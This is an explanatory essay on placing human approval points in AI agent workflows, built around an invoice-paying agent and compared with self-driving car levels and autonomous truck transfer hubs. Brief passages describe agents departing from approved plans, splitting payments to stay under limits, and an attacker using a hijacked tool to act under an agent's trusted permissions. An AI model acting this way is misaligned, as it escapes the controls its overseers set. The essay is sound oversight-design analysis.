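# Designing human handoff points in staged deployment of autonomous AI workflows

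## What a handoff point is and why its position matters

A handoff point is a place in a task where control passes from an AI system to a person, or back. For example, a driver takes the wheel when an automated car leaves the motorway, or an accounts clerk approves a payment that software has prepared. The boundary is the line between the steps the system does and the steps people do. Designers choose where to put it and can move it later.

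### An agent that pays invoices

Most of the office systems in question are AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. There is no agreed definition, but agents usually also do some of their own planning and decision-making, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that want to use them. A multi-step workflow is a job made up of such steps, each building on the results of earlier ones.

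A company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent opens each invoice and reads the supplier, amount and bank account. It compares these with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. Then it assigns the cost to a budget, drafts the payment and, if the company lets it, releases the money and files the paperwork.

The boundary could fall almost anywhere along that chain. IMDA distinguishes four degrees of human involvement, all of which fit the example. A clerk might review every action. The agent might need approval before any payment, or only before payments above a set amount. Or it might make every payment without approval, with someone auditing the records afterwards.

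Staged deployment means giving a system more of a job as evidence builds that it handles the part it already has. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends raising an agent's access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has taken roughly this approach with coding agents since October 2025. It began with its own employees working on non-critical systems, without connections to outside tool servers. Developers at other agencies come next, then contractors.

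The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this means the invoice agent may read and match invoices but should not release money. Some companies have already gone further. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm that IMDA describes, has an agent that pays its monthly salaries. Before each run, the firm declares a limit on the total amount the agent can transfer.

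### Driving automation: Levels 2, 3 and 4

Engineers have already developed a vocabulary for a similar division of labour in road vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none to full, and the three in the middle are relevant here.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions. The person behind the wheel may stop watching, but must take over when the system requests it. SAE International compares this to responding to a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored the alarm. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, because the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop if no one takes over, for example by first leaving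 the traffic lanes.

Both Level 3 and Level 4 cars may prompt the person to drive, so the difference between the levels is easy to miss. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, separates them by why the person needs to drive when prompted. At Level 3 it is "in order to maintain safety", and at Level 4 it is to reach the destination. Someone who sleeps through the prompt may crash at Level 3, whereas a Level 4 car will park.

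Levels 2 to 4 apply only within a system's operating conditions (its "operational design domain" in engineering terms), meaning the roads, weather, tasks or inputs for which it has approval to work alone. One of SAE International's examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a fenced seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by prescribed roads and only in daytime. For the invoice agent, the conditions might be suppliers already on file, a single currency, amounts under €5,000 and a matching purchase order. The level alone is a poor guide to how hard a system's job is. Level 4 shuttles have run on closed airport tracks for decades, while a Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather has a much harder job.

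### Three ways for control to pass

A planned handoff happens at a known step that designers fix in advance, whatever the system produces. For example, a driver takes over when a Level 4 motorway system reaches the end of the motorway, and a human driver takes the load onward when a driverless truck pulls into a transfer hub. The equivalent in an agent's workflow is a checkpoint, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines as a pause at a predetermined step, regardless of the quality of the output or the agent's confidence in it. The invoice agent would stop at every drafted payment until the clerk had approved, rejected or corrected it. An auditor would then know exactly where a person looked, but the clerk would also have to look at the hundreds of invoices with nothing wrong with them.

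A requested handoff starts during the task, when the system meets something it cannot handle. In SAE International's example, a Level 3 car whose radar fails alerts the driver and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, to give the driver time to take over. In office work, the equivalent is an escalation. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector organisation whose agent sorts incoming PDFs, emails and receipts and sends each to the responsible unit. The designers first considered a checkpoint where an expert would confirm every dispatch. As the classifier improved, they left the checkpoint out of the working system, and now only items on which its confidence falls below a threshold go to an expert. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement, so the case doesn't show whether the designers' reasoning was sound. An escalation also depends on the system detecting its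 own problem. An invoice agent can stop and ask when it finds a new bank account for an old supplier, but it won't ask if it misreads €1,500 as €15,000 with high confidence.

In an intervention, a person watching the system catches an error it has missed and takes control without any request from it. *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, describes a crash involving Raffi Krikorian, who used to run Uber's self-driving division. His Tesla was making a turn under its Level 2 system when the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. The post points out that the computer is already wrong by the time a person intervenes, so better communication from it may only mean more wrong information.

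In an office, a clerk might intervene by halting a payment run after spotting the same invoice twice. The best figures on intervention come from programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured how often they interrupted it in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), while experienced users did so in around 9%. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they let the agent run without approving anything also rose, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Experienced users gave up checkpoints and relied more on intervention.

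Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which seems partly right. But in a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A count of interruptions also misses errors that nobody noticed.

### What the position of the boundary may change

The position of a handoff point determines what a person is aware of when it is time to check. Around 2014, Google lent self-driving cars to employees for their commutes and filmed them. The system did nearly all the driving, and the employees were there to take over. Two former engineers, quoted on DSHR's Blog, said the cameras showed employees climbing into the back seat and, in one case, out of a window. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, said people found it hard to take over because "they have lost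 contextual awareness". Google dropped the handoff to the driver.

In an accounts office, a clerk who matches invoices to orders has the order in mind when she approves the payment. If an agent does the matching, she loses that context and judges a summary, which on most days contains no errors. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean rubber-stamping. But it may also mean that the agent makes few errors. To tell which, a company would have to know how many errors there were to catch.

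The boundary also determines which skills people keep using. In a 2017 thought experiment, DSHR's Blog describes a car that hands over to its driver once in 15,000 miles, which is less than once a year for a typical driver. The driver might take over 50 times in a lifetime, each time in a situation too complex for the software. Better technology makes this problem worse, because the driver has had less practice before each handoff. The figures are invented, but the problem doesn't depend on them, and it applies to office work in much the same way. IMDA adds that agents take over the entry-level tasks from which new staff usually learn the trade. After a few years, a company might have nobody in accounts who has ever matched an invoice by hand.

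The position of a handoff point can also affect who can fairly be held responsible for a mistake. SAE International assigns roles by design rather than behaviour, so a driver who neglects to watch a driver-assistance system still has the role of driver. It also states that these roles are technical, not legal, and the distinction matters in an office too. Suppose the company requires the clerk's approval for every payment, and 400 arrive in a day. Even without breaks, she has little more than a minute for each. Her name is on the approvals, but it is doubtful that she had enough control over the outcome to justify blaming her. Removing her does not make responsibility clearer. The Australian Signals Directorate describes several agents that approve payments together and produce an error. Investigators struggle to establish which component or design choice was at fault because each agent had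 a narrow part and the logs are fragmented.

These effects can work against each other. Suppose the company pushes the boundary outward, so that the clerk sees only the invoices the agent cannot resolve. She has more time for each, which should help her check. But these are the hardest cases, and she no longer gets daily practice on easy ones. A designer who looks only at error rates in the first month will see the benefit of the extra time but not the effect of the lost practice.

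### Why driving is the comparison, and where it is weak

Researchers have measured handoffs in vehicles for years, but in agents' workflows only recently. They have timed how quickly drivers respond to a request to take over and observed what drivers pay attention to when little happens. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study cited by Krikorian found that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control.

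In a small study in real traffic around San Francisco, described in *Levels of What?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2021) put 20 drivers in a car that appeared to offer both Level 2 and Level 4 automation. A hidden driver in the back seat did the system's part. The researchers told participants that they were responsible in the first mode but not in the second, where they would get a minute's warning before having to drive again. When asked afterwards to explain the two modes, participants talked mostly about their own part: what they had to do, how much attention it took, and who had control. Novakazi and colleagues argue that designs built on the engineers' levels confuse users, who can then be mistaken about who is driving.

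The comparison has at least three weak points, the first of which is time. A vehicle at speed cannot pause, so a Level 3 system must keep driving while it waits for a person, whereas an invoice can wait in a queue until Monday, with perhaps a late fee. IMDA accordingly recommends that systems deny an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, a rule that would not suit a moving car. Many software agents can therefore have a safe stopping state, the safety property of Level 4, far more easily than a car can. This holds only until the agent takes an irreversible step, because pausing it afterwards does not help. Safin and Balta separate drafts and pending records, which are easy to undo, from payments and final submissions, which are not.

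Another difference is that a driver supervises one vehicle, while an office worker may supervise many agents. Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's guidance, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost all its functions. Experiments with a single driver provide little evidence about what happens when several systems need the same person at once. Robotaxis are a closer comparison, since each remote worker covers many cars. DSHR's Blog estimates that Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for some 2,000 cars, or nearly 30 cars per person. They can cover so many because the cars stop somewhere safe first and the staff advise the cars rather than drive them.

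The last difference is the most troublesome for staged deployment. A driver who takes over too late finds out within seconds, but software errors may stay hidden for weeks. A duplicate payment, for example, may go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts or the supplier reports it. Deliberate fraud can stay hidden longer. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because they show a trusted agent taking every action. A month without complaints about an invoice agent is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than a month without crashes is for a car. A company that expands the agent's share of the work on that basis may be relying on a record that contains undetected errors.

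## Splitting a job at a planned stop, as truck transfer hubs do

A long truck trip is mostly highway driving, which is easier to automate than driving on the streets around warehouses, where trucks meet pedestrians, junctions and loading docks. For *Driverless?*, a report on the future of trucking, the sociologist Viscelli (2018) asked developers when trucks would drive themselves. The most ambitious expected it on a few stretches of highway within three years, but the vast majority thought safe and reliable local driving was decades away.

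Transfer hubs are yards near highway exits where people hand trailers over to driverless trucks at one end of a highway trip and collect them at the other. They let a company automate highway driving before it can automate driving on local streets. The trucks are Level 4 systems designed to drive themselves only on certain highways, and each hub is a planned handoff point.

### A trip through two hubs

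Suppose a factory sends a trailer to a warehouse 400 km away. Factory staff load the trailer, and a local driver couples it to her tractor (the front of the truck, with the engine and cab). She drives to a nearby hub and uncouples the trailer. She or a hub worker then supervises while a driverless tractor couples to it. In Viscelli's account, the same person might also check that the driverless truck has fuel and is safe to drive.

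The driverless truck takes the highway to a hub near the destination and leaves the trailer there. Another local driver takes the trailer to the warehouse. Uber Freight, a freight broker that hopes to run such networks, says people will still handle driving on city streets, loading and unloading, security checks at gates, and freight documents.

All this relies on "drop-and-hook", as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking points out. A driver drops one trailer and hooks up another that is ready to go, so nobody waits for a trailer to be loaded. The factory's driver can leave the hub with a trailer bound for her own town. The driverless truck can take its next load to a different city, since it has no driver who needs to get home.

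### Other ways to divide the trip

A company could also keep the tractor and trailer together and change only the driver. Uber did this in a well-known demonstration that Viscelli describes. A person drove to the interstate, the truck drove itself along it, and a person took over again for the local streets. Embark, a start-up, instead passed its trailers to ordinary Ryder trucks. Uber tried trailer swaps too. Overdrive's *Uber looks to ‘take the driver out of the vehicle’* describes one at a weigh station in Topock, Arizona, where a local carrier took the load on towards its destination in California. A licensed driver sat in Uber's truck the whole time, so the test covered the handoff but not driving with nobody aboard.

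Swapping the trailer between tractors means each tractor can suit its own part of the trip. The local one can be electric and needs no bed, while the highway one can have the gearing, tyres and shape for steady high speed. If only the driver changes, an expensive self-driving tractor has to sit idle at loading docks. A driver also has to be waiting at the right exit and then needs a way home.

Viscelli set out six scenarios. For a designer, they differ mainly in where control passes and whether the truck is moving at the time.

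In one scenario, the driver stays on board and sleeps while the truck handles the highway. A typical load travels about 500 miles, and the highway part might take nine hours. US law requires a ten-hour break, so the driver would wake up before completing the required rest, with a delivery to make and another load to collect. Viscelli compares this to the life of driver trainers, who sleep while the trainee drives and often work more than 100 hours a week. He considers the arrangement highly undesirable for most of the industry.

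In another scenario, operators in a control centre drive the trucks through local streets by wireless link. The handoff happens with no one at the truck, and the signal may fail partway down a street. Viscelli rates this the least likely of the six scenarios as a general system, although he thinks control centres may well "rescue" driverless trucks for short periods.

Two scenarios involve platoons, in which trucks follow one another closely under electronic control. In the simpler version, every truck has a driver. The lead truck controls the speed and braking of the truck behind it, whose driver still steers. In the more ambitious version, one person drives the lead truck and driverless trucks follow, pulling trailers that local drivers have brought to a hub. The driverless trucks mostly follow the lead driver's decisions and only have to keep their lane. If the link fails, they must reach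 a safe place on their own or under a remote operator's control. Viscelli thought this version faced fewer technical problems than fully driverless trucks and would create better jobs, but he found little interest in it in Silicon Valley.

*Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) renews the case for platoons led by a human driver, especially in snow and on remote roads. It reviews 53 major truck crashes in North America and attributes 58.5% mainly to the truck's driver. That seems a better argument for automation than for keeping a person in front, and the study did not test a platoon. Its argument about stopping is stronger. A driverless truck that cannot cope may pull onto the highway shoulder, where it is a hazard to other traffic. A person in the lead truck could often resolve the problem without stopping, but would have to do so at speed,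 with several trucks following.

In the remaining scenario, apart from the trailer swap itself, driverless trucks run from one facility to another with no handoff on the road, and staff at each site do the coupling, fuelling and inspection. Viscelli expected this only for sites within a few miles of an interstate, once trailer swaps were working. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Volvo, Waabi Start Commercial Autonomous Operations in Texas* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the two companies started hauling freight directly to a customer's partner facilities on the Dallas–Houston route "without handoffs", though an observer still sits in the driver's seat. Aurora, which launched a driverless freight service on the same route in 2025, is also moving beyond hubs. McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* (2024) forecasts that the industry will eventually need no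 hubs.

Hubs may therefore be temporary. They are still worth studying because researchers have worked out in unusual detail what a planned stop costs and when it is justified.

### What the split costs

Lee, Dalmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, built a model at Georgia Tech that decides which loads should go through hubs. It measures cost in kilometres of ordinary truck driving. On a direct trip, one truck takes the load to its destination and comes back empty, so the cost is the distance out plus the distance back. The cost of a hub trip is:

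(1 − α) × autonomous distance + local distance ÷ (1 − β)

The discount for autonomous distance, α, reflects the saving on drivers' pay. If α is 25%, a driverless kilometre costs three-quarters as much as an ordinary one. Autonomous distance includes the empty driving a truck does to reach its next load. The share of local driving done empty is β. The model does not plan the local drivers' routes, so it accounts for their empty driving by scaling up their loaded distance. If β is 25%, 60 km of local driving with a load counts as 80 km.

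Lee and colleagues used data on 6,842 loads that Ryder, a large US trucking and logistics company, had to move in the first four weeks of October 2019. Ryder paid for part of the research. The loads travelled 390 km on average, and every truck came back empty because Ryder had found no return load. To place the hubs, the researchers grouped the pickup and delivery addresses into 100 clusters and chose the truck stop nearest the centre of each. They allowed half an hour to load or unload a driverless truck and let pickups happen up to an hour earlier or later than planned.

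With 100 driverless trucks and α at 25%, the cheapest plan sent 4,828 loads through hubs. Total distance fell by 13.0% and cost by 25.2%. Just under half of the cost saving comes directly from α. That figure is an assumption, but a cautious one, since an earlier study predicted that driverless trucks would be 29% to 45% cheaper per mile. The rest of the saving comes from driving less. The driverless trucks were empty for 29% of their distance, compared with 50% for the direct trucks, because they could work through the night and go wherever the next load was.

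These results come from a simulation in which trucks never break down, storms never close highways, and a local driver is always available. The cost formula also leaves out the expense of building and staffing the hubs.

### Why some loads are better left whole

The other 2,014 loads stayed on direct trucks. To see why, take the 400 km load again, with α and β both at 25% and driverless trucks empty for 29% of their distance. A direct trip costs 800.

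Suppose the hubs are 30 km from each end and 380 km apart. A driverless truck covers about 535 km to carry a load between them, because 29% of its driving is empty. At three-quarters of the normal cost per kilometre, this costs as much as 401 km of normal driving. The 60 km of local driving adds the equivalent of 80 km, for a total of about 481 km, a saving of 40%.

If the hubs are instead 80 km from each end, and so 320 km apart, the highway part falls to 338, but the local part rises to 213. The total is about 551, and the saving drops to 31%. Lengthening the local legs by 100 km in all adds 133 to the cost, while the shorter highway leg cuts only 63.

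The local legs cost the same however long the highway leg is, so splitting a short trip saves less. This fits the case study, whose totals imply that loads sent directly travelled about 288 km on average and loads sent through hubs about 431 km. More hubs would shorten the local legs, and when Lee and colleagues added hubs to the model, more loads went through them. Even with only 50 hubs, the network was at least 19.7% cheaper than direct trips.

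Apart from distance, a load may bypass the hubs because a driverless truck is too far away to arrive within the pickup window or would save more by carrying another load. With more driverless trucks, more loads went through hubs, but the savings levelled off at around 100 trucks.

Time spent at the hub also affects the saving. Lee and colleagues varied the time for loading or unloading from zero to two hours, since operators might want longer inspections. As the stop got longer, fewer loads went through hubs, but the total saving fell much less than the number of loads did, because the loads dropped were those that had gained least from the split. A thorough check at a planned stop may therefore be practical if the stop is used only for the jobs that benefit most from it.

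### If the truck would have found a return load

Everything so far assumes that the direct truck comes back empty, which is the worst case for direct trips. Most trucks drive a smaller share of their miles empty. The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry body, put the average share at 16.7% in 2024, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. Uber Freight's *Can empty miles in freight be eliminated?* (2023) gives estimates from about 15% to 35% and favors the top of that range, arguing that surveys miss the small carriers that do much of the empty driving.

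The table applies these figures to the 400 km load. The direct cost is 400 divided by the share of distance the truck drives loaded.

| Direct truck's distance driven empty | Direct cost | Hubs 30 km from each end (481) | Hubs 80 km from each end (551) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the case study | 800 | 40% cheaper | 31% cheaper |
| 35%, Uber Freight's estimate | 615 | 22% cheaper | 10% cheaper |
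| 16.7%, the industry survey | 480 | about the same | 15% dearer |
| 0%, a return load every time | 400 | 20% dearer | 38% dearer |

Using the survey's figure, the nearer hubs only break even and the farther ones lose money. This slightly understates the value of hubs, because the 29% of empty driving for driverless trucks comes from loads that were hard to pair up. A network that carried ordinary freight would probably also find more return loads for its trucks. Uber Freight simulated a centrally planned network in which trucks drove only 12.5% of their distance empty. With that figure, the cost through the nearer hubs falls to about 406, roughly 15% below the direct cost of 480. So hubs may well save money on ordinary freight, but the case study's 25.2% is a poor estimate of how much.

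### Staffing the hubs

A hub also needs people and space. Lee, Boonbandansook and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint Programming to Improve Hub Utilization in Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, used the same Ryder loads to work out how many trucks each hub must be able to load or unload at once. The cheapest transport plan doesn't limit this number, so trucks sometimes bunch up. The researchers kept every truck's route but shifted its times within the allowed windows, which cut the capacity the network needed by 42%. They had to move only 13% of loadings, most by half an hour or less. The hub near Louisville, Kentucky, went from needing seven loading places to needing two.

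They estimate that this would save $15.2 million a year in wages, if each place needs a mechanic around the clock at $57,557 a year for each shift. By the same figures, about 120 places would remain, and staffing them would cost about $21 million a year. In the 2024 model, the entire saving on transport is about $22 million a year at the researchers' rate of $1.25 per kilometre. Neither paper compares the two sums, but on these assumptions the mechanics' wages would use up almost the whole saving.

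The mechanics would also have little to do. Each of the 4,828 loads passes through two hubs, so a hub would handle fewer than four trailers a day on average, at half an hour each. A network of 100 hubs would be hard to justify for one company's most awkward loads. Hubs would need to serve many shippers, or their staff would need other work between trucks. The same problem arises wherever a person has to be available at a handoff point that few jobs pass through.

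Uber Freight's *Our new report examines the future of autonomous trucking* includes the cost of running the hubs in its estimates. If the "middle mile", the driverless part of the trip, costs $1 per mile, the company estimates that hubs would work financially for everyone involved on 80% of routes. At $2 per mile, the share falls to 40%. Longer routes do better because the local legs make up less of the cost, which agrees with the Georgia Tech results.

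The company hopes to sell this service, and its figures depend on assumptions that favour it. One assumption, according to a chart caption in Automotive Fleet, is that drop-and-hook makes each local haul $76 cheaper by saving the driver's time. Uber Freight's $1 target is also demanding because it has to cover fuel and hubs, while the industry survey put the cost of running an ordinary truck at $1.78 per mile before fuel.

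### What makes a hub a good place to hand over

The cost model shows when a company can afford a planned stop. Whether the stop is a good place to hand over control depends on other factors, and a transfer hub does well on most of them.

At a transfer hub, the trailer is safely parked before the handoff begins, so it stays parked if the handoff fails. If the local driver is 20 minutes late, the trailer waits in the yard and nobody is in danger. The local driver can also assess the situation before starting to drive, whereas a driver who takes over a moving car has to understand the situation while controlling the vehicle.

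But this lack of urgency depends on slack in the schedule. Cutting Louisville from seven places to two saves money, but when three trucks arrive together, one has to wait, and staff may hurry the inspection. Lee and colleagues' method should help, because it can draw up a new schedule within seconds when a truck is late, but a manager who wants careful checks may still prefer to pay for a spare place.

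A worker at the hub can also walk around the trailer and check the tyres, lights, brakes and door seal before anyone accepts it. In their work on hub capacity, Lee and colleagues suggest that two hours for loading or unloading may be realistic if staff inspect the vehicle every time it enters or leaves. This inspection can catch a worn tyre but not a flaw in how the software merges into traffic, so the company needs other evidence that the software will drive well for the next 380 km before it sends the truck onto the highway.

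Finally, only one party at a time has custody of the trailer, which is attached to the local tractor, parked in the yard or attached to the driverless tractor. If staff check the seal at every arrival and departure, they can trace a broken seal to a single leg of the trip or to the yard, although this doesn't settle who is legally liable. By contrast, in a platoon led by a human driver, control is shared for hours. After a crash, investigators would have to work out from recorded data whether the lead driver braked too late or the truck behind responded too slowly.

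A drafted payment in the invoice agent's queue has many of the same advantages, but the clerk who reviews it needs more information than the driver who collects a trailer at the second hub. The driver needs a sound trailer and an address, and doesn't need to know how the truck got there. The clerk's decision depends on what the agent did earlier, so if the payment screen shows only a supplier and a total, the planned stop gives her plenty of time but very little to inspect.

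## Choosing where people step into an agent's workflow

A transfer hub sits near a highway exit because the driving changes there. Office work rarely has such an obvious handoff point. The invoice agent can go from opening a PDF to sending money within minutes, and every step looks much the same on a screen, so the company has to work out where a person should step in.

### Marking up the steps

The designer first lists the workflow's steps, each with one action and one result. For every step, she notes whether someone can undo it, whether a person can check the result, what an error costs if it gets past that step, and whether the work can wait there without harm. The table shows these notes for the invoice agent at a British company, with invented costs.

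| Step | Can someone undo it? | Can a person check the result? | Cost of an error that gets past | Can the work wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | Yes | Yes, against the PDF | Depends on the later steps, which all use these figures | Yes |
| Match it to the order and delivery record | Yes | Yes, against both records | The company may pay for goods it never received | Yes |
| Assign the cost to a budget (account coding) | Yes, with a later correction | Yes, if the person knows the budgets | £15 | Yes |
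| Draft the payment | Yes, by deleting the draft | Yes, against the invoice and supplier file | Nothing until release | Yes |
| Release the payment | Often not | Yes, but too late | £2,000 | Until the due date |
| File the paperwork | Yes | Yes | A few minutes' searching | Yes |

Most of the rows look harmless. The risk jumps between drafting a payment and releasing it, because after release the clerk can no longer fix an error by deleting the draft and has to ask the recipient to send the money back.

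Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. A payment to a fraudster is just as hard to recover if the finance director approved it. But designers can sometimes change the action. In "write staging", the agent creates only a draft or pending record, and a separate step makes it final. The invoice workflow already has this split. If a system doesn't support drafts, a developer can build a holding area in front of it, though this adds some delay.

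Deciding what counts as reversible takes care. In their document-sorting case, Safin and Balta classify sending an email to the responsible unit as reversible, partly because the recipients can correct a mistake. That seems fair for a misrouted receipt, but if the attachment is someone's medical record, the wrong people may have read it before the mistake is corrected.

The checking column is also easy to fill in too generously. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents' work. They ran tests and looked at results, but neither gave them the evidence they needed to spot a hidden defect. A designer should therefore write down what evidence the reviewer needs. For a drafted payment, this includes the bank account in the supplier file, which the clerk has to look up herself rather than read from the agent's summary.

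The harm from an error includes its effect on any later work that builds on it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that in long tasks that are hard to verify, early errors compound over every later step. If the agent reads euros as pounds, the mistake may pass through the budget and into the payment. But if a later check would catch the mistake anyway, an earlier check saves only the work done between the two.

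Some steps need a person even when the agent makes no error, because they involve a choice. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were happy to delegate searching and configuration, but wanted to make important decisions themselves, such as financial ones that are hard to reverse. They also expected the agent to ask when several options were reasonable. For example, an invoice agent might find that the company can either pay now and get a 2% discount or keep its cash for another month. Both options are reasonable, so somebody in finance should choose.

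Developers of coding agents already seem to place approvals roughly this way. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", specifications that keep an agent working without step-by-step prompts. Of these loops, 36% included human approval, mainly before actions that were destructive, involved money, or affected live systems or outside parties.

### Ways to involve a person

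*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) sorts developers' oversight into limits set in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), a study of how developers approve agents' plans, reports that live monitoring is rare. Checkpoints and escalations bring a person in during the work without requiring them to watch all of it.

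A checkpoint suits a step that warrants review regardless of what the agent produces. One of Safin and Balta's examples is a tool that matches community projects to public funding programmes. Before searching, the tool shows the applicant a profile drawn from her description, with the amount, location and type of project, and lets her correct it. The check takes little effort because the applicant knows the right answers, and it comes early because a wrong location could spoil every match.

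For escalation, Safin and Balta tell designers to ask whether reliability varies between inputs and whether the system can detect doubtful cases while it runs. Detection is the difficult part because, as Reid and colleagues warn, the confidence that language models report is often wrong. It is safer to trigger escalation on facts that ordinary software can check, such as a missing purchase order or a bank account that differs from the supplier file. *CURA* (2026) also puts the trigger outside the agent, with an alarm that responds to a computer-using agent's behaviour. Each escalation needs to include a clear reason, because vague or constant requests erode people's trust in the system.

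When people approve an agent's plan, they make the decision before any work starts, when changing course is easiest, and one approval can cover dozens of steps. This suits a one-off job, such as clearing a backlog of 600 old invoices, better than daily processing, where the plan is always the same. However, the reviewer can only judge what the agent expects to happen. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that could not work because of a network restriction, which another team had recorded deep in its wiki. The agent had overlooked the restriction, and someone reading only the plan could not have known about it.

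With a standing rule, the company decides once for a whole class of actions. For example, the agent may match invoices, must ask before paying a new supplier, and may never edit bank details. The rule adds almost no work per action. It is most dependable when the payment tool enforces it, because the tool then rejects a forbidden payment whatever the model outputs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of every action.

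Permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result, the problem named in the title of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). An agent with a limit of £5,000 per payment could pay a £12,000 bill in three parts without breaking the rule. A clerk who approved each part separately might miss it too, because she can't see from one payment that it is part of a larger bill. A weekly limit on the total paid to each supplier would catch it.

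Reviewing work afterwards suits steps that are easy to undo. Someone can check a sample of last month's budget codes in one sitting, and the results help the company estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. Better tools may not make these reviews much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for checking an agent's finished work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

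A workflow normally combines several of these options. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit form of oversight for each kind of high-impact action, such as a transfer or a deletion, while logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing. A reasonable first design for the invoice agent would let it read, match and code invoices under standing rules. The agent would escalate mismatches and changed bank details, and stop at a checkpoint before every release. Someone would review a sample of the budget codes once a month.

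### Experiments on approving plans and approving steps

The most direct comparison is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025). Its analysis covers 248 online participants who did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each main step into an action. In one version it did everything alone. In the others, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each action as it came up, or do both.

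The table gives the share of tasks that ended with a correct result, overall and for three of the six tasks.

| Task | Agent alone | Approve steps | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting alarms (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (good plan, poor execution) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

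The overall differences were not statistically significant, but two tasks show which errors people could fix by editing the plan and which by approving individual steps. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Editing the plan sometimes fixed this, but approving steps could not. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. People had little chance of correcting that unless they saw the individual steps.

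Plan editing also hurt results when the plan was already correct. In the alarm task, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the steps that followed. Part of this drop may be due to the strict format He and colleagues used, which allowed only one action per main step. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current agents. The findings about people are probably less dated. Among participants who could not edit a flawed plan, between 79% and 97%, depending on the task and group, said they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

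In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies with 48 people on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions to the same degree once they became visible. A company that approves plans therefore still needs a way to catch errors while the agent works.

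Felder and colleagues' interviews with ten software practitioners suggest why plan approval can be weak. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them without scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. That approach is sensible when the work is reversible, but it would be a bad way to review payments.

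Felder and colleagues then built an editor, Waypoint, that separates the assumptions in a plan from the instructions. It shows whether each assumption rests on evidence in the code, an outside source, a test still to come or nothing. In a trial, 16 developers each planned one software feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Waypoint, more of their comments concerned what the software should do and how to verify it. They reported feeling more in control, but reviewing took longer.

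An agent may not follow the plan a person approved. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which programming agents often departed from the plans they were given. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent whose software enforces the approved limits. A scientist sees a card showing the aim, the method, the samples the agent may use and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. After she approves it, the software checks every submission against those limits without asking her again. The same arrangement would work for the backlog of 600 invoices. The clerk could approve a list of suppliers and a total, and the payment tool would refuse anything outside them.

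### How agents pause

The simplest pause offers two buttons, approve and reject. Neither suits a clerk reviewing a drafted payment with the right supplier but the wrong amount. *Magentic-UI* (2025) is a Microsoft agent that plans with its user and asks before risky actions. Its users endorsed the stops before payments, but four of them asked for a third choice.

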